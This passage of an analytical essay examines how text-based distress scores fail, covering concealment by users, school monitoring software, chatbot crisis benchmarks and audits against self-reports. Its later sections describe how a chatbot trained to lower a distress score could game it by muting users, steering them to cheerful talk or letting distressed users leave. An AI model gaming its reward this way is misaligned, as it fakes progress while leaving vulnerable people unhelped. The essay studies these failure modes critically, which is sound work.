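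In a later experiment, 132 service members reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than in an anonymous computer survey, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Veterans more open with a virtual human than a survey*. The interview was also anonymous, so anonymity alone doesn't explain the gap. A friendly conversation may help people admit symptoms, or it may lead some to describe ordinary bad days as symptoms. Telling which happened would require checking the symptom counts against clinical interviews.

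People now give similar reasons for confiding in chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to one during a mental health crisis, and 26 percent said they had not wanted to burden another human. One respondent's distress was about being LGBTQ+, and they had not come out to family or friends. Since everyone surveyed had already confided in a chatbot, the survey can't show how many people also hide their distress from chatbots.

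*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by MPR News, shows how much more openly a person can speak to one audience than to another. In the autumn of 2024 Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. They knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist.

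She used ChatGPT mostly for tasks such as finding recipes and applying for jobs. She had also instructed it to act as a therapist, and told it she was having suicidal thoughts. It advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her therapist and her closest friend had not known how ill she was. Months later, they learned of the conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

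A detector would have had direct statements to work with in the chatbot log but very little in her therapy sessions, which were meant for such statements. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that shame kept her daughter silent. Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* also quotes Reiley as writing that talking to a robot "had fewer consequences".

Reiley thinks that without the chatbot, more of this would have reached the people around her daughter. She may be right, but her daughter might also have told nobody, and one case can't settle it. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who read the log for NPR, criticized the chatbot for never exploring why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

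### When people learn what a flag does

Lucas's participants opened up when they believed that nobody was observing. A service that acts on distress scores removes that condition for users who know how it works. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that lets a user name someone to alert. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short message without any of the chat.

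Nobody appears to have published a comparison of users' wording before and after they learned that distress triggers an alert, a call to their parents or a switch to a different model. The evidence that users change their wording in response is indirect, and most of it comes from therapy. Nine of the TikTok videos described honest disclosure that ended in a hospital stay. One of Blanchard's respondents wrote that everyone they had met with experience of the mental health system "knows exactly what to say". *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical paper, describes a patient who learns that disclosure leads to control, then completes the safety plan, appears cooperative and keeps quiet. Its main evidence is a survey of 66 clients that seems to overlap with Blanchard's, so the paper mainly contributes a proposed mechanism rather than new data.

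*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that some chatbot users found scripted crisis referrals "arbitrary" and "unsettling" and felt that they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". A user who wants the conversation to continue therefore has a reason to soften her next message. In the simulations in *TherapyProbe* (2026), chatbots recognized direct statements of crisis but missed indirect ones, so a user who tones down her words only to avoid a scripted reply could lose the help as well.

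Suppose that 100 users of a service are in serious distress, and that 80 of them say so plainly while 20 only hint. A detector that flags 90 percent of the plain messages and 20 percent of the hints finds 72 + 4 = 76 of them. The service then announces that it will report flagged users to an outside contact, and 40 of the people who had been plain begin to hint instead. The detector now finds 36 + 12 = 48 of the same 100 people.

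The detector's sensitivity has fallen from 76 to 48 percent, though neither the software nor its accuracy on the original benchmark has changed. A manager who treats the score as a measure of felt distress would report that distress had fallen by more than a third.

If a flag instead moved people up a waiting list, some might overstate how bad they feel to see a counsellor sooner. If 30 of the 900 other users did this, the detector would flag about 27 of them, and distress would seem to have risen when it had not.

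The same problem affects public statistics. OpenAI has reported that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.35 million people if 900 million use it each week. If one in ten of them began to hide these thoughts, the count would drop by 135,000 without any of them feeling better.

People who hide, soften or stage their distress change their own scores. The fifth premise, that score and feeling stay linked once someone acts on the score, therefore fails even without the kind of optimizer described in most discussions of Goodhart's law, someone pushing a score up or down.

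The people who stop disclosing distress first are probably those with the most to lose. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) describes clients as weighing the risks of disclosure against its benefits. Suppose a client rates the benefit of getting help at 5 points and the harm of a forced hospital stay at 50. She should speak if she thinks the chance of being admitted is below 5 / 50, or 10 percent. For a client who has been admitted before and rates the harm at 200, the threshold is 2.5 percent. A parent in a custody dispute may reason the same way about losing a child. The announcement therefore leads some kinds of people to stop disclosing distress much sooner than others.

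Many clients had exaggerated ideas of what would happen if they spoke, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. A client who stays silent because she believes that any mention of suicide leads to a locked ward might speak if she learned that the real chance was 2 percent. A service could get more candour by explaining exactly what triggers an alert and letting users choose who receives it.

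Some people also want someone to notice their distress. A TikTok creator whose therapist had praised her progress captioned a video "was hoping you would see right through me". An alert might give a user like her a reason to write more openly.

The service can find out which effect is larger only by checking its scores again after it starts acting on them. Following Deming and colleagues' sealed envelope, it could ask a random sample of users how they feel, through a channel that cannot trigger an alert, and compare their answers with their scores before and after the announcement. Users would have to believe that their answers could not trigger an alert, and people in immediate danger would still need a separate, clearly marked way to get help.

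## The structure of the errors

Martin's messages mislead a detector because he can't name what he feels, and other people's mislead it because they choose to hide it. A single equation can describe both cases, along with the other failures so far:

score = b + λD + noise

A detector's score can be modeled as b + λD + noise, where D is the distress a person feels and λ is how much the score rises with each extra point of felt distress. The term b is the person's habitual tone, meaning the average score her messages would get if she felt no distress. Noise covers whatever else varies from message to message, such as topic, word choice and detector errors. Psychologists use similar equations for questionnaire items. The relationship between feelings and words may not be linear, but the equation separates errors that call for different remedies.

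The table gives invented values for six writers, on a scale of felt distress from 0 to 10 and without noise.

| Writer | b | λ | Score at distress 2 | Score at distress 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical writer | 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Ruth, who habitually reassures people | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Someone who calls every late train "awful" | 4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| Martin, who cannot name his feelings | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
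| Someone who jokes more as things get worse, taken literally | 3 | -0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Someone who hides serious distress | 1, falling to -3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Ruth at her worst scores lower than the train passenger on an ordinary day (4.8 against 5.2), so a clinic that ranked them by score would call the wrong person. But Ruth's score rises by 3.6 as her distress grows, as much as the typical writer's does. A clinic that compared her messages with her own earlier ones would see the change, because a constant b cancels out when one of her scores is subtracted from another.

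That doesn't work for Martin, whose score rises by only 0.6. Alexithymia lowers λ, which shrinks changes over time as well as differences between people. It may also raise b, since Lee and colleagues found that people high in alexithymia use slightly more negative words.

Norms can shift b or λ for a whole group. In Rai and colleagues' study, a detector that counts "I" had a higher b for Black participants than for White participants, and its λ for Black participants was near zero. Such shifts also distort comparisons between groups. Smirnov and colleagues' bias attribution factor measures this distortion between men and women.

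Irony can make λ negative. If someone makes more cheerful-sounding jokes on worse days, a detector that scores the jokes by their literal meaning gives lower scores as distress rises. Concealment makes b depend on D. The last writer in the table is as open as anyone about small troubles and changes tone only when the truth might have consequences, so the score falls as distress rises from 2 to 8.

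Martin and the concealer both score 1.8 at distress 8, the same score a typical writer would get at distress 1.3. The score alone cannot distinguish the three, because one number cannot determine b, λ and D. Martin needs someone to ask him concrete questions, the concealer needs a reason to trust whoever is asking, and the typical writer needs no help.

Most of the assumptions needed to read a score as felt distress are about this equation. λ has to be above zero, λD has to be large compared with the noise, and b and λ have to be the same for everyone and stay the same once someone acts on the score. If b or λ differs between people or situations, the score has *differential error*. More data of the same kind reduces noise but does not remove this error. The next three calculations are illustrations with simplified assumptions, not estimates for a particular product.

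### Choosing the most distressed tenth

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 clients but only enough staff to telephone 100, so it calls those with the most negative text scores. Assume scores and distress both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.34, the strength of the link Faust and colleagues found between clients' sentiment and their symptoms.

If the clinic could choose people by distress itself, the 100 it called would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by score multiplies this figure by the correlation between score and distress, 0.34, which gives 0.60. The people it calls do feel worse than average, but by about a third as much as the 100 most distressed clients.

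The chosen clients average √(1 − 0.34²) × 1.75, or 1.65, standard deviations above the mean on the part of the score unrelated to distress. That part comes from things like habitual tone, a gloomy topic or luck, so the clinic has mostly selected people who write negatively.

About 24 of the 100 clients called would be among the 100 most distressed, and about 27 would be less distressed than average. Calling clients at random would reach about 10 of the most distressed, and about half of those called would be less distressed than average. Using the score would reach more than twice as many of the most distressed clients, but would still miss about 76 of them.

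Measurement error in the questionnaire explains only a little of this. If its symptom section is as reliable as the whole OQ-45 (0.84 on retesting), correcting for the error would raise the chosen clients' average from 0.60 to 0.65 standard deviations above the mean.

How many distressed clients the clinic eventually reaches depends on whether noise or habit causes the misses. Suppose the clinic repeats the exercise for four weeks and everyone's distress stays the same. If each week's misses were independent, about two thirds of the most distressed clients would get at least one call (1 − 0.76⁴). If the misses came entirely from habitual tone, the share would stay at 24 percent, because the clinic would call the same people every week and never call Ruth.

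### Averaging over many people

A newspaper that wants to know how its readers feel as a group has an easier task, provided that its errors are independent. Let the community's mood vary from day to day with a variance of 0.01, and let each person's score differ from it with a variance of 1. That second figure includes the person's own mood, since only the community's mood matters here. The correlation between community mood and the average score of *n* people is then

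√(0.01 / (0.01 + 1/*n*)).

The errors may also include a shared bias, which shifts everyone's wording on the same day without changing how they feel. A football match might fill a forum with mock despair, or the detector might misscore a new slang term. If the shared bias also has a variance of 0.01, it adds another 0.01 to the denominator.

| People averaged each day | Correlation with community mood | With a shared bias |
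|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.71 |

Without the shared bias, one person's score is almost useless as a guide to the community, but 1,000 people's scores together are an excellent guide. The shared bias keeps the correlation from exceeding 0.71, however many people the newspaper adds.

Pellert and colleagues had about 22,600 forum posts a day, so individual noise should have mattered little. The correlation of 0.93 suggests that shared bias was small too.

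Their longer comparison gives more reason for caution. From September 2020 to December 2021, a much longer period than the 20-day mood survey, daily sentiment on the newspaper's forum and on Austrian Twitter correlated at 0.53. If both tracked one common mood equally well and their errors were independent, each would have correlated with that mood at √0.53, or 0.73. The newspaper's readers and Twitter users may also have felt differently, which would lower the 0.53 correlation even if the scores had no error.

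The correlation also depends on how much mood really changes. Suppose the variance of community mood falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 in a quiet month. With 1,000 people, the correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.85 without the shared bias, and from 0.69 to 0.43 with it. Pellert and colleagues also say their method works best when mood varies a lot.

### Flagging a rare state

Averaging across people cannot make crisis flags more accurate, because each flag has to identify an individual. Suppose 1 percent of a service's 10,000 users are in serious distress, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It flags 80 of the 100 distressed users, but also 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 people. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14 percent, are correct.

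Catching more cases would barely change the share of flags that are right. Even at 100 percent sensitivity, only 17 percent would be right. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 percent, with sensitivity still at 80, would bring that share to 45 percent, because the false alarms come from the large group that is not distressed. A benchmark made up only of distressed users therefore cannot measure specificity, which matters most for false alarms.

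Sensitivity and specificity are also averages over people with different values of b and λ. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the six writers' scores and flag any message that scores above 5, the detector would flag about 79 percent of the typical writer's messages at distress 8 and 42 percent of Ruth's, but fewer than 1 percent of Martin's or the concealer's. It would also flag 58 percent of the train passenger's messages at distress 2. Reporting one sensitivity for all six would hide that the detector consistently misses the same people.

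How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers, because a police visit can seriously harm someone who didn't need it, while a helpline number would only irritate them briefly.

### Alerts in schools

Some of the most consequential distress flags are used in schools. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* for the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, described software from the American company Gaggle, which about 1,500 school districts used to monitor some 6 million students. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school devices and accounts. When it finds possible signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious.

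Vendors don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the best evidence comes from school districts' records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the district of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

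Officials judged a third of the alerts worth attention, which is higher than the 14 percent in the calculation, but the two figures are not comparable. Gaggle's reviewers had already removed some false alarms, the alerts also covered nudity and threats, and the officials judged whether something needed attention, not how the student felt.

Records from Vancouver, Washington, suggest how much habit and topic can affect who gets flagged. In one year, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10 percent of the district. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. Students there may have been more distressed, but they may also write more fiction, and one of them ended up in the principal's office over a short story with mildly violent imagery. A classifier that scores stories as if they were diary entries gives a student who writes a lot of fiction a high b.

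Flags can also have severe consequences. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety program over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law that allows compulsory mental health examinations. An attorney told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic. A hospitalization shows that adults were worried enough to act, but it is weaker evidence of distress than the student's own account.

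The software has probably helped some students. Officials in Lawrence say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often learn of a problem only through an alert. The counsellor also said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. This kind of concealment makes b depend on D. But one student in a district near Seattle, possibly a victim of trafficking, asked for help by writing messages that the student knew a staff member would read.

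These records don't show how many distressed students triggered no alert. Schools investigate the students the software flags, so a count of confirmed alerts can help estimate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence.

### Flags and recognition in chatbots

Serious distress is rarer still in general chatbot traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

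At 0.05 percent, a million messages include 500 with such signs. If a detector found 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages, a far lower false-alarm rate than in the earlier example, it would flag 400 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Only 29 percent of its flags would be right. A company that counted flags would report about 1,400 messages, nearly three times the true number.

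In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this with testing for a rare disease. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. The announcement doesn't include the detector's sensitivity or positive predictive value, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.15 percent might be error.

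Current language models usually recognize distress when clinicians write it into a conversation. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with a checklist for each of what a good reply should do. Three language models judged the replies of 25 models against the checklists. The median model met 82.5 percent of the criteria for identifying distress, and scores ranged from 20.2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 93.3 percent for the best model.

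Even when a model met every criterion for identifying distress in a conversation, it missed at least one recommended resource, such as a particular crisis service, 35.3 percent of the time. In a sample of 200 such conversations, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent.

Like DeepSuiMind, the test of implied suicidal thoughts, this benchmark contains only users in distress, so the 82.5 percent resembles a sensitivity without a matching specificity. It is also a rough sensitivity, because the judges scored what a reply showed, and a model that noticed the distress without mentioning it might fail. Three clinicians who labelled a sample of replies agreed on only 75.1 percent of the identification criteria, the lowest of the benchmark's seven dimensions. Rein and colleagues attribute the low agreement to uncertainty over whether a reply has to name the distress or can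 show recognition by acting on it.

One commercial model in the test returned an empty reply to 7.5 percent of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2 percent of conversations in the escalating distress category but only 0.8 percent of conversations about planning a suicide. The filter apparently reacted more to heated language than to danger, so a calm message about a plan would get through.

*K-Bench* (2026) mixes conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse with conversations that involve no risk, so it can show whether a model sees a crisis where none exists. In August 2026, the evaluation group Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide.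 School software also struggles with short stories. Real traffic contains far more unclear cases than clinicians' scripts do.

### Emotion recognition under EU law

The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition, but its rules mostly don't cover text. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that this ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and that the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, exclude written text.

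The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that software uses biometric data if it infers emotion from how someone types, but not if it analyses the tone of a typed article. A program that looks for sadness in the text of a student's essay would therefore seem to fall outside the emotion recognition rules, while one that infers sadness from the timing of the student's keystrokes would fall inside them. Other parts of the AI Act and data protection law may still apply to both.

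The Act justifies its ban partly on the grounds that emotion recognition has limited reliability and generalizes poorly. Text scores have the same weaknesses because b and λ differ between groups.

### Correcting scores with self-reports

A service can correct much of the error in its averages by asking a random sample of users how they feel. Suppose a detector gives 100,000 users an average distress score of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The service privately asks 500 of them, chosen at random, and all answer. They report an average distress of 3.8, while the detector gave the same people an average score of 3.0. The detector therefore underestimated their distress by an average of 0.8, and adding this to 2.9 gives a corrected average of 3.7 for all users.

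The service can make the correction without knowing why the detector was wrong. A random sample contains people like Ruth and the train passenger in about the same proportions as the whole user base, so the average difference of 0.8 already includes their errors. But the correction inherits the errors of self-report, so if Martin answers that he is fine, it will miss his distress too.

The scores may add little to the survey. With the best statistical weighting, 500 answers combined with the scores are as precise as 500 / (1 − *r*²) answers alone, where *r* is the correlation between scores and self-reports. That is about 2,600 answers if *r* is 0.9, but only 565 if *r* is 0.34. Adding the whole average difference, as in the example, can be less precise than using the survey alone. If scores and self-reports have equal variance, this happens whenever *r* is below 0.5, and the service should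 then give the scores less weight.

Counting distressed people requires a slightly different audit. In a service of 100,000 users with the rates from the earlier calculation, the detector flags 5,750 people. Suppose the service asks 500 of them and finds 70 who are distressed, which implies about 805 in the whole flagged group. It also asks 2,000 of the 94,250 unflagged users and finds 4 who are distressed, which implies about 190 more. The estimated total is about 1,000, close to the true 1 percent.

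The estimate of missed people is imprecise. With only 4 cases in the sample, a standard calculation puts the number anywhere from about 50 to 480. A service that audited only its flags, as schools in effect do, would have no estimate of how many people it missed.

These corrections barely improve individual scores. Adding 0.8 to everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so Ruth still scores below the train passenger. The service could instead use the audit to estimate the felt distress that goes with each score. With a correlation of 0.34, someone who scores 2 standard deviations above the mean is probably about 0.7 above it in felt distress, but the plausible range runs from 1.2 below to 2.5 above. Without any score, the range would be from 2 below to 2 above. The estimate is less misleading than the raw score, but it still can't show whether this person is distressed.

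To correct Ruth's score, the service would have to ask her how she feels. A few private reports could reveal her usual tone, and reports from both good and bad weeks could reveal her λ. Her scores might then be worth following between reports, as long as her habits stayed the same. Martin's reports would not help, because he can report only what he recognizes.

The people who respond also have to be a random sample. If the most distressed users ignore the survey, the correction will be too small. If only 20 of the 500 are veterans, the correction for veterans will be rough, so the service would need a larger sample from any group it wanted to report on. It would also have to repeat the audit after any change to the detector, the threshold or the consequences of a flag.

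## How optimizing a distress score goes wrong

An audit against private self-reports can show how inaccurate a detector's scores are at the time of the audit. If a developer then trains a chatbot to lower those scores, the training changes the errors that the audit measured. Premise 5, that scores still track feelings once someone acts on the scores, has already failed for people who learn what happens when they are flagged. Training can break the link even if users don't know they are being scored.

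*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and reward to adjust a system's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is its next reply. Each action receives a numerical *reward*, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards over the whole conversation, usually with less weight on later ones. Training samples replies from the current policy and adjusts the policy to make replies with higher returns more likely. If the reward is minus the distress score of the user's next message, training reinforces whatever replies tended to come before low scores.

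### How a reply can lower the score

Suppose a reply changes a person's felt distress from D to D′, and also changes her habitual tone from b to b′ and the openness of her wording from λ to λ′. Leaving noise aside, her score changes by

(b′ + λ′D′) − (b + λD) = λ′(D′ − D) + D(λ′ − λ) + (b′ − b).

The change in the score is λ′(D′ − D) + D(λ′ − λ) + (b′ − b), where primes mark the new values. Only the first term measures whether she was helped. The second lowers the score when her words express less of the distress she feels, and the third lowers it when her tone becomes more cheerful, whatever she feels.

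The typical writer in the earlier table had b = 1 and λ = 0.6, so at distress 8 she scored 5.8. Three very different replies could bring her to 3.4:

| Effect of the reply | Felt distress | λ | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps her solve half the problem | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.4 |
| It reacts stiffly, so she shares half as much | 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.4 |
| It jokes along, so she adopts a breezier tone | 8 | 0.6 | -1.4 | 3.4 |

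All three replies earn the same reward. Premise 5 requires λ and b to stay put, which would leave only the helpful reply.

The equation also rewards the chatbot more for helping people whose distress shows in their writing. Easing the typical writer's distress by 4 points lowers her score by 2.4, but the same relief lowers the score of Martin, who can't name his feelings, by only 0.4. It raises the score by 0.8 for the person who jokes more as things get worse, whose λ is -0.2, so the training would penalize helping him. The reward for muting people is largest when they are most distressed, since cutting λ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.8 at distress 8 and by 0.2 at distress 2.

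The average distress score can also fall because distressed users leave. Suppose 900 users score 2 and 100 score 8, for an average of 2.6. If half of the 100 find the chatbot useless and stop writing, the average drops to 2.3 without anyone feeling better. The chatbot would have to lower the scores of all 100 by nearly 3 points each to reduce the average as much by helping them. If users instead leave because the chatbot helped them recover and they no longer need it, the average is higher than it would be if they had stayed.

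### Two replies to Ruth

Suppose Ruth's felt distress is 6 and she masks 2 points of it, so her message scores 4. Reply A asks what has been keeping her awake and helps her plan a talk with her manager. Reply B says she seems to have it under control and asks about her weekend.

| | Felt distress | Masking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After reply A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After reply B | 6 | 4 | 2 |

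Suppose a user has been hiding how she feels, and a detector scores the distress in her messages. Reply A eases her distress, but because someone has taken her seriously, she stops hiding how she feels and her score rises by 1. Reply B leaves her as miserable as before and teaches her to say less, so her score falls by 2. An optimizer that minimizes the score picks Reply B.

With λ fixed at 1 and masking counted as a negative b, the equation gives a score change of −1 + 0 + 2 = 1 for reply A and 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 for reply B. The detector measures expressed distress correctly in both cases.

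One answer is to reward the whole conversation instead of the next message, so that the benefits of reply A have time to show. Suppose that after reply A, Ruth's next messages score 5, 4, 3 and 2 as the plan starts to work, and every later message scores 1. After reply B, every message scores 2. The total after A is lower than the total after B only from the eleventh message onwards, and later still if the training gives less weight to later rewards. Rewarding the whole conversation helps, but many conversations end before ten messages, and Ruth may recover offline.

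### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Suppose a service tries many replies, which differ in how much they ease distress (variance 1) and in unrelated influences on the next message, such as a change of subject (variance 3). If these are independent and follow bell curves, a reply that lowers the score by 4 points more than average is expected to ease distress by only 4 × 1/(1 + 3), or 1 point, more than average. The service has still chosen a good reply, but its benefit is smaller than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any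 inexact measure.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes the score into a range where its usual relation to distress no longer holds. In ordinary messages, fewer distress words may well go with less distress. But after a chatbot has been trained for months to lower the score, its users might mostly write "ok" and "thanks". The detector would score these messages as perfectly calm even if the users felt bad, because few distressed people in its training data wrote so little.

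*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimizer changes something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, people who talk about gardening may have low distress scores because they tend to do so in good weeks. A chatbot that steers a miserable user towards talking about her garden can lower her score without making her feel better. Ye and colleagues' therapy-skills chatbot may have had a similar effect, though it wasn't trained on the score, because its sessions could end with a calm practice reply. A more accurate detector would not prevent this, because the talk really is cheerful.

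In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people undermine a measure while pursuing their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, perhaps a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A counselling service could create a similar problem by paying staff according to how far clients' scores fall during a session. A counsellor could earn the bonus by first asking about the worst moment of the week and ending with what went well, whether or not the client felt better. Users who tone down a message to avoid an alert are another example.

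### How far optimization can go before it does harm

Most chatbot developers use people's preferences, not distress scores, as the reward. Annotators compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to get high scores from that model. Because these scores only approximate what people want, researchers have used this setup to study what happens when a chatbot is trained too heavily to raise an imperfect score.

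The best-known experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

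The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers wrote *d* for the distance between the optimized model and the original (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes a little more than choosing the best of 1,000 replies. It is back to zero at a *d* of 5, and beyond that the optimized model is worse than the original. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training labels reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

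They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the optimized model will produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

Gao and colleagues name as their experiment's main limitation that it treats the gold model as correct by definition, whereas human labels can differ from what people really want. Most distress detectors learn from readers' impressions, so even if a chatbot's optimization stopped at the peak of the curve, it would have minimized the distress that readers perceive, and felt distress might have stopped improving much earlier.

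Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

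√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons, and with noise-free labels the square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain. The pattern persisted when about a third of the labels were flipped at random.

According to the formula, optimizing beyond a K of about log M gains nothing and risks harm. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the possible gain by only about 41 percent. A service that trained on users' private self-reports would face the same limit. It would do worse with ordinary distress labels, because the theory assumes that labels are noisy but unbiased, and Ruth's reassurances are biased in the same direction every time.

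### When a correlated score is safe to optimize

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. Researchers have worked out several conditions under which optimizing a proxy does help, and a distress score can be checked against each of them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest definition. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy that improves the proxy can make the true outcome worse. Ruth's two replies show that the distress score is hackable, since B scores better but A eases her distress more. A score can be hackable even if it ranks every individual reply correctly. Suppose three replies ease distress by 0, 1 and 3 points and lower the score by 0, 2 and 3. A chatbot that alternates between the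 worst and best replies eases distress by 1.5 on average and lowers the score by 1.5. One that always gives the middle reply gets a better score, lowering it by 2, but eases distress by only 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial, such as a constant, or ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. But useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. A clinic could therefore limit its software to a few fixed conversation plans and use private self-reports to test whether the score ranks them correctly.

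Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a more realistic position. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of *r* with the true reward in the situations that an existing *base policy* encounters, and then ask how far a new policy can safely depart from that base. With all gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

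where χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the old one.

Suppose training raises the share of one kind of reply from 10 to 30 percent and shrinks the others in proportion. Then χ² = 0.3²/0.1 + 0.7²/0.9 − 1 = 0.44. If *r* is 0.34, the strength of the link between sentiment and symptoms in the therapy sessions Faust and colleagues studied, the score has to improve by 0.63 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any benefit. That is nearly the most it can improve with a change of this size, which is 0.67. If *r* were 0.9, an improvement of 0.29 would be enough. The formula guarantees nothing for replies that the old chatbot never gave.

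The borrowed 0.34 is also a generous estimate of *r*. The formula needs the correlation between the score and real benefit across a chatbot's own conversations and replies, which nobody seems to have measured for distress.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy, with a weaker penalty when *r* is higher. They tested it in five settings, three of which appear here. Higher numbers are better within each row:

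| True reward | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.15 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -47.6 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the traffic simulation, cars trained with average speed as the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. A chatbot could likewise improve its average distress score by abandoning the few users whose distress is hardest to reduce. The results with the penalty use the best penalty strength for each setting, but a developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst true reward that a given correlation with the proxy allows, and reports better worst-case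 results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

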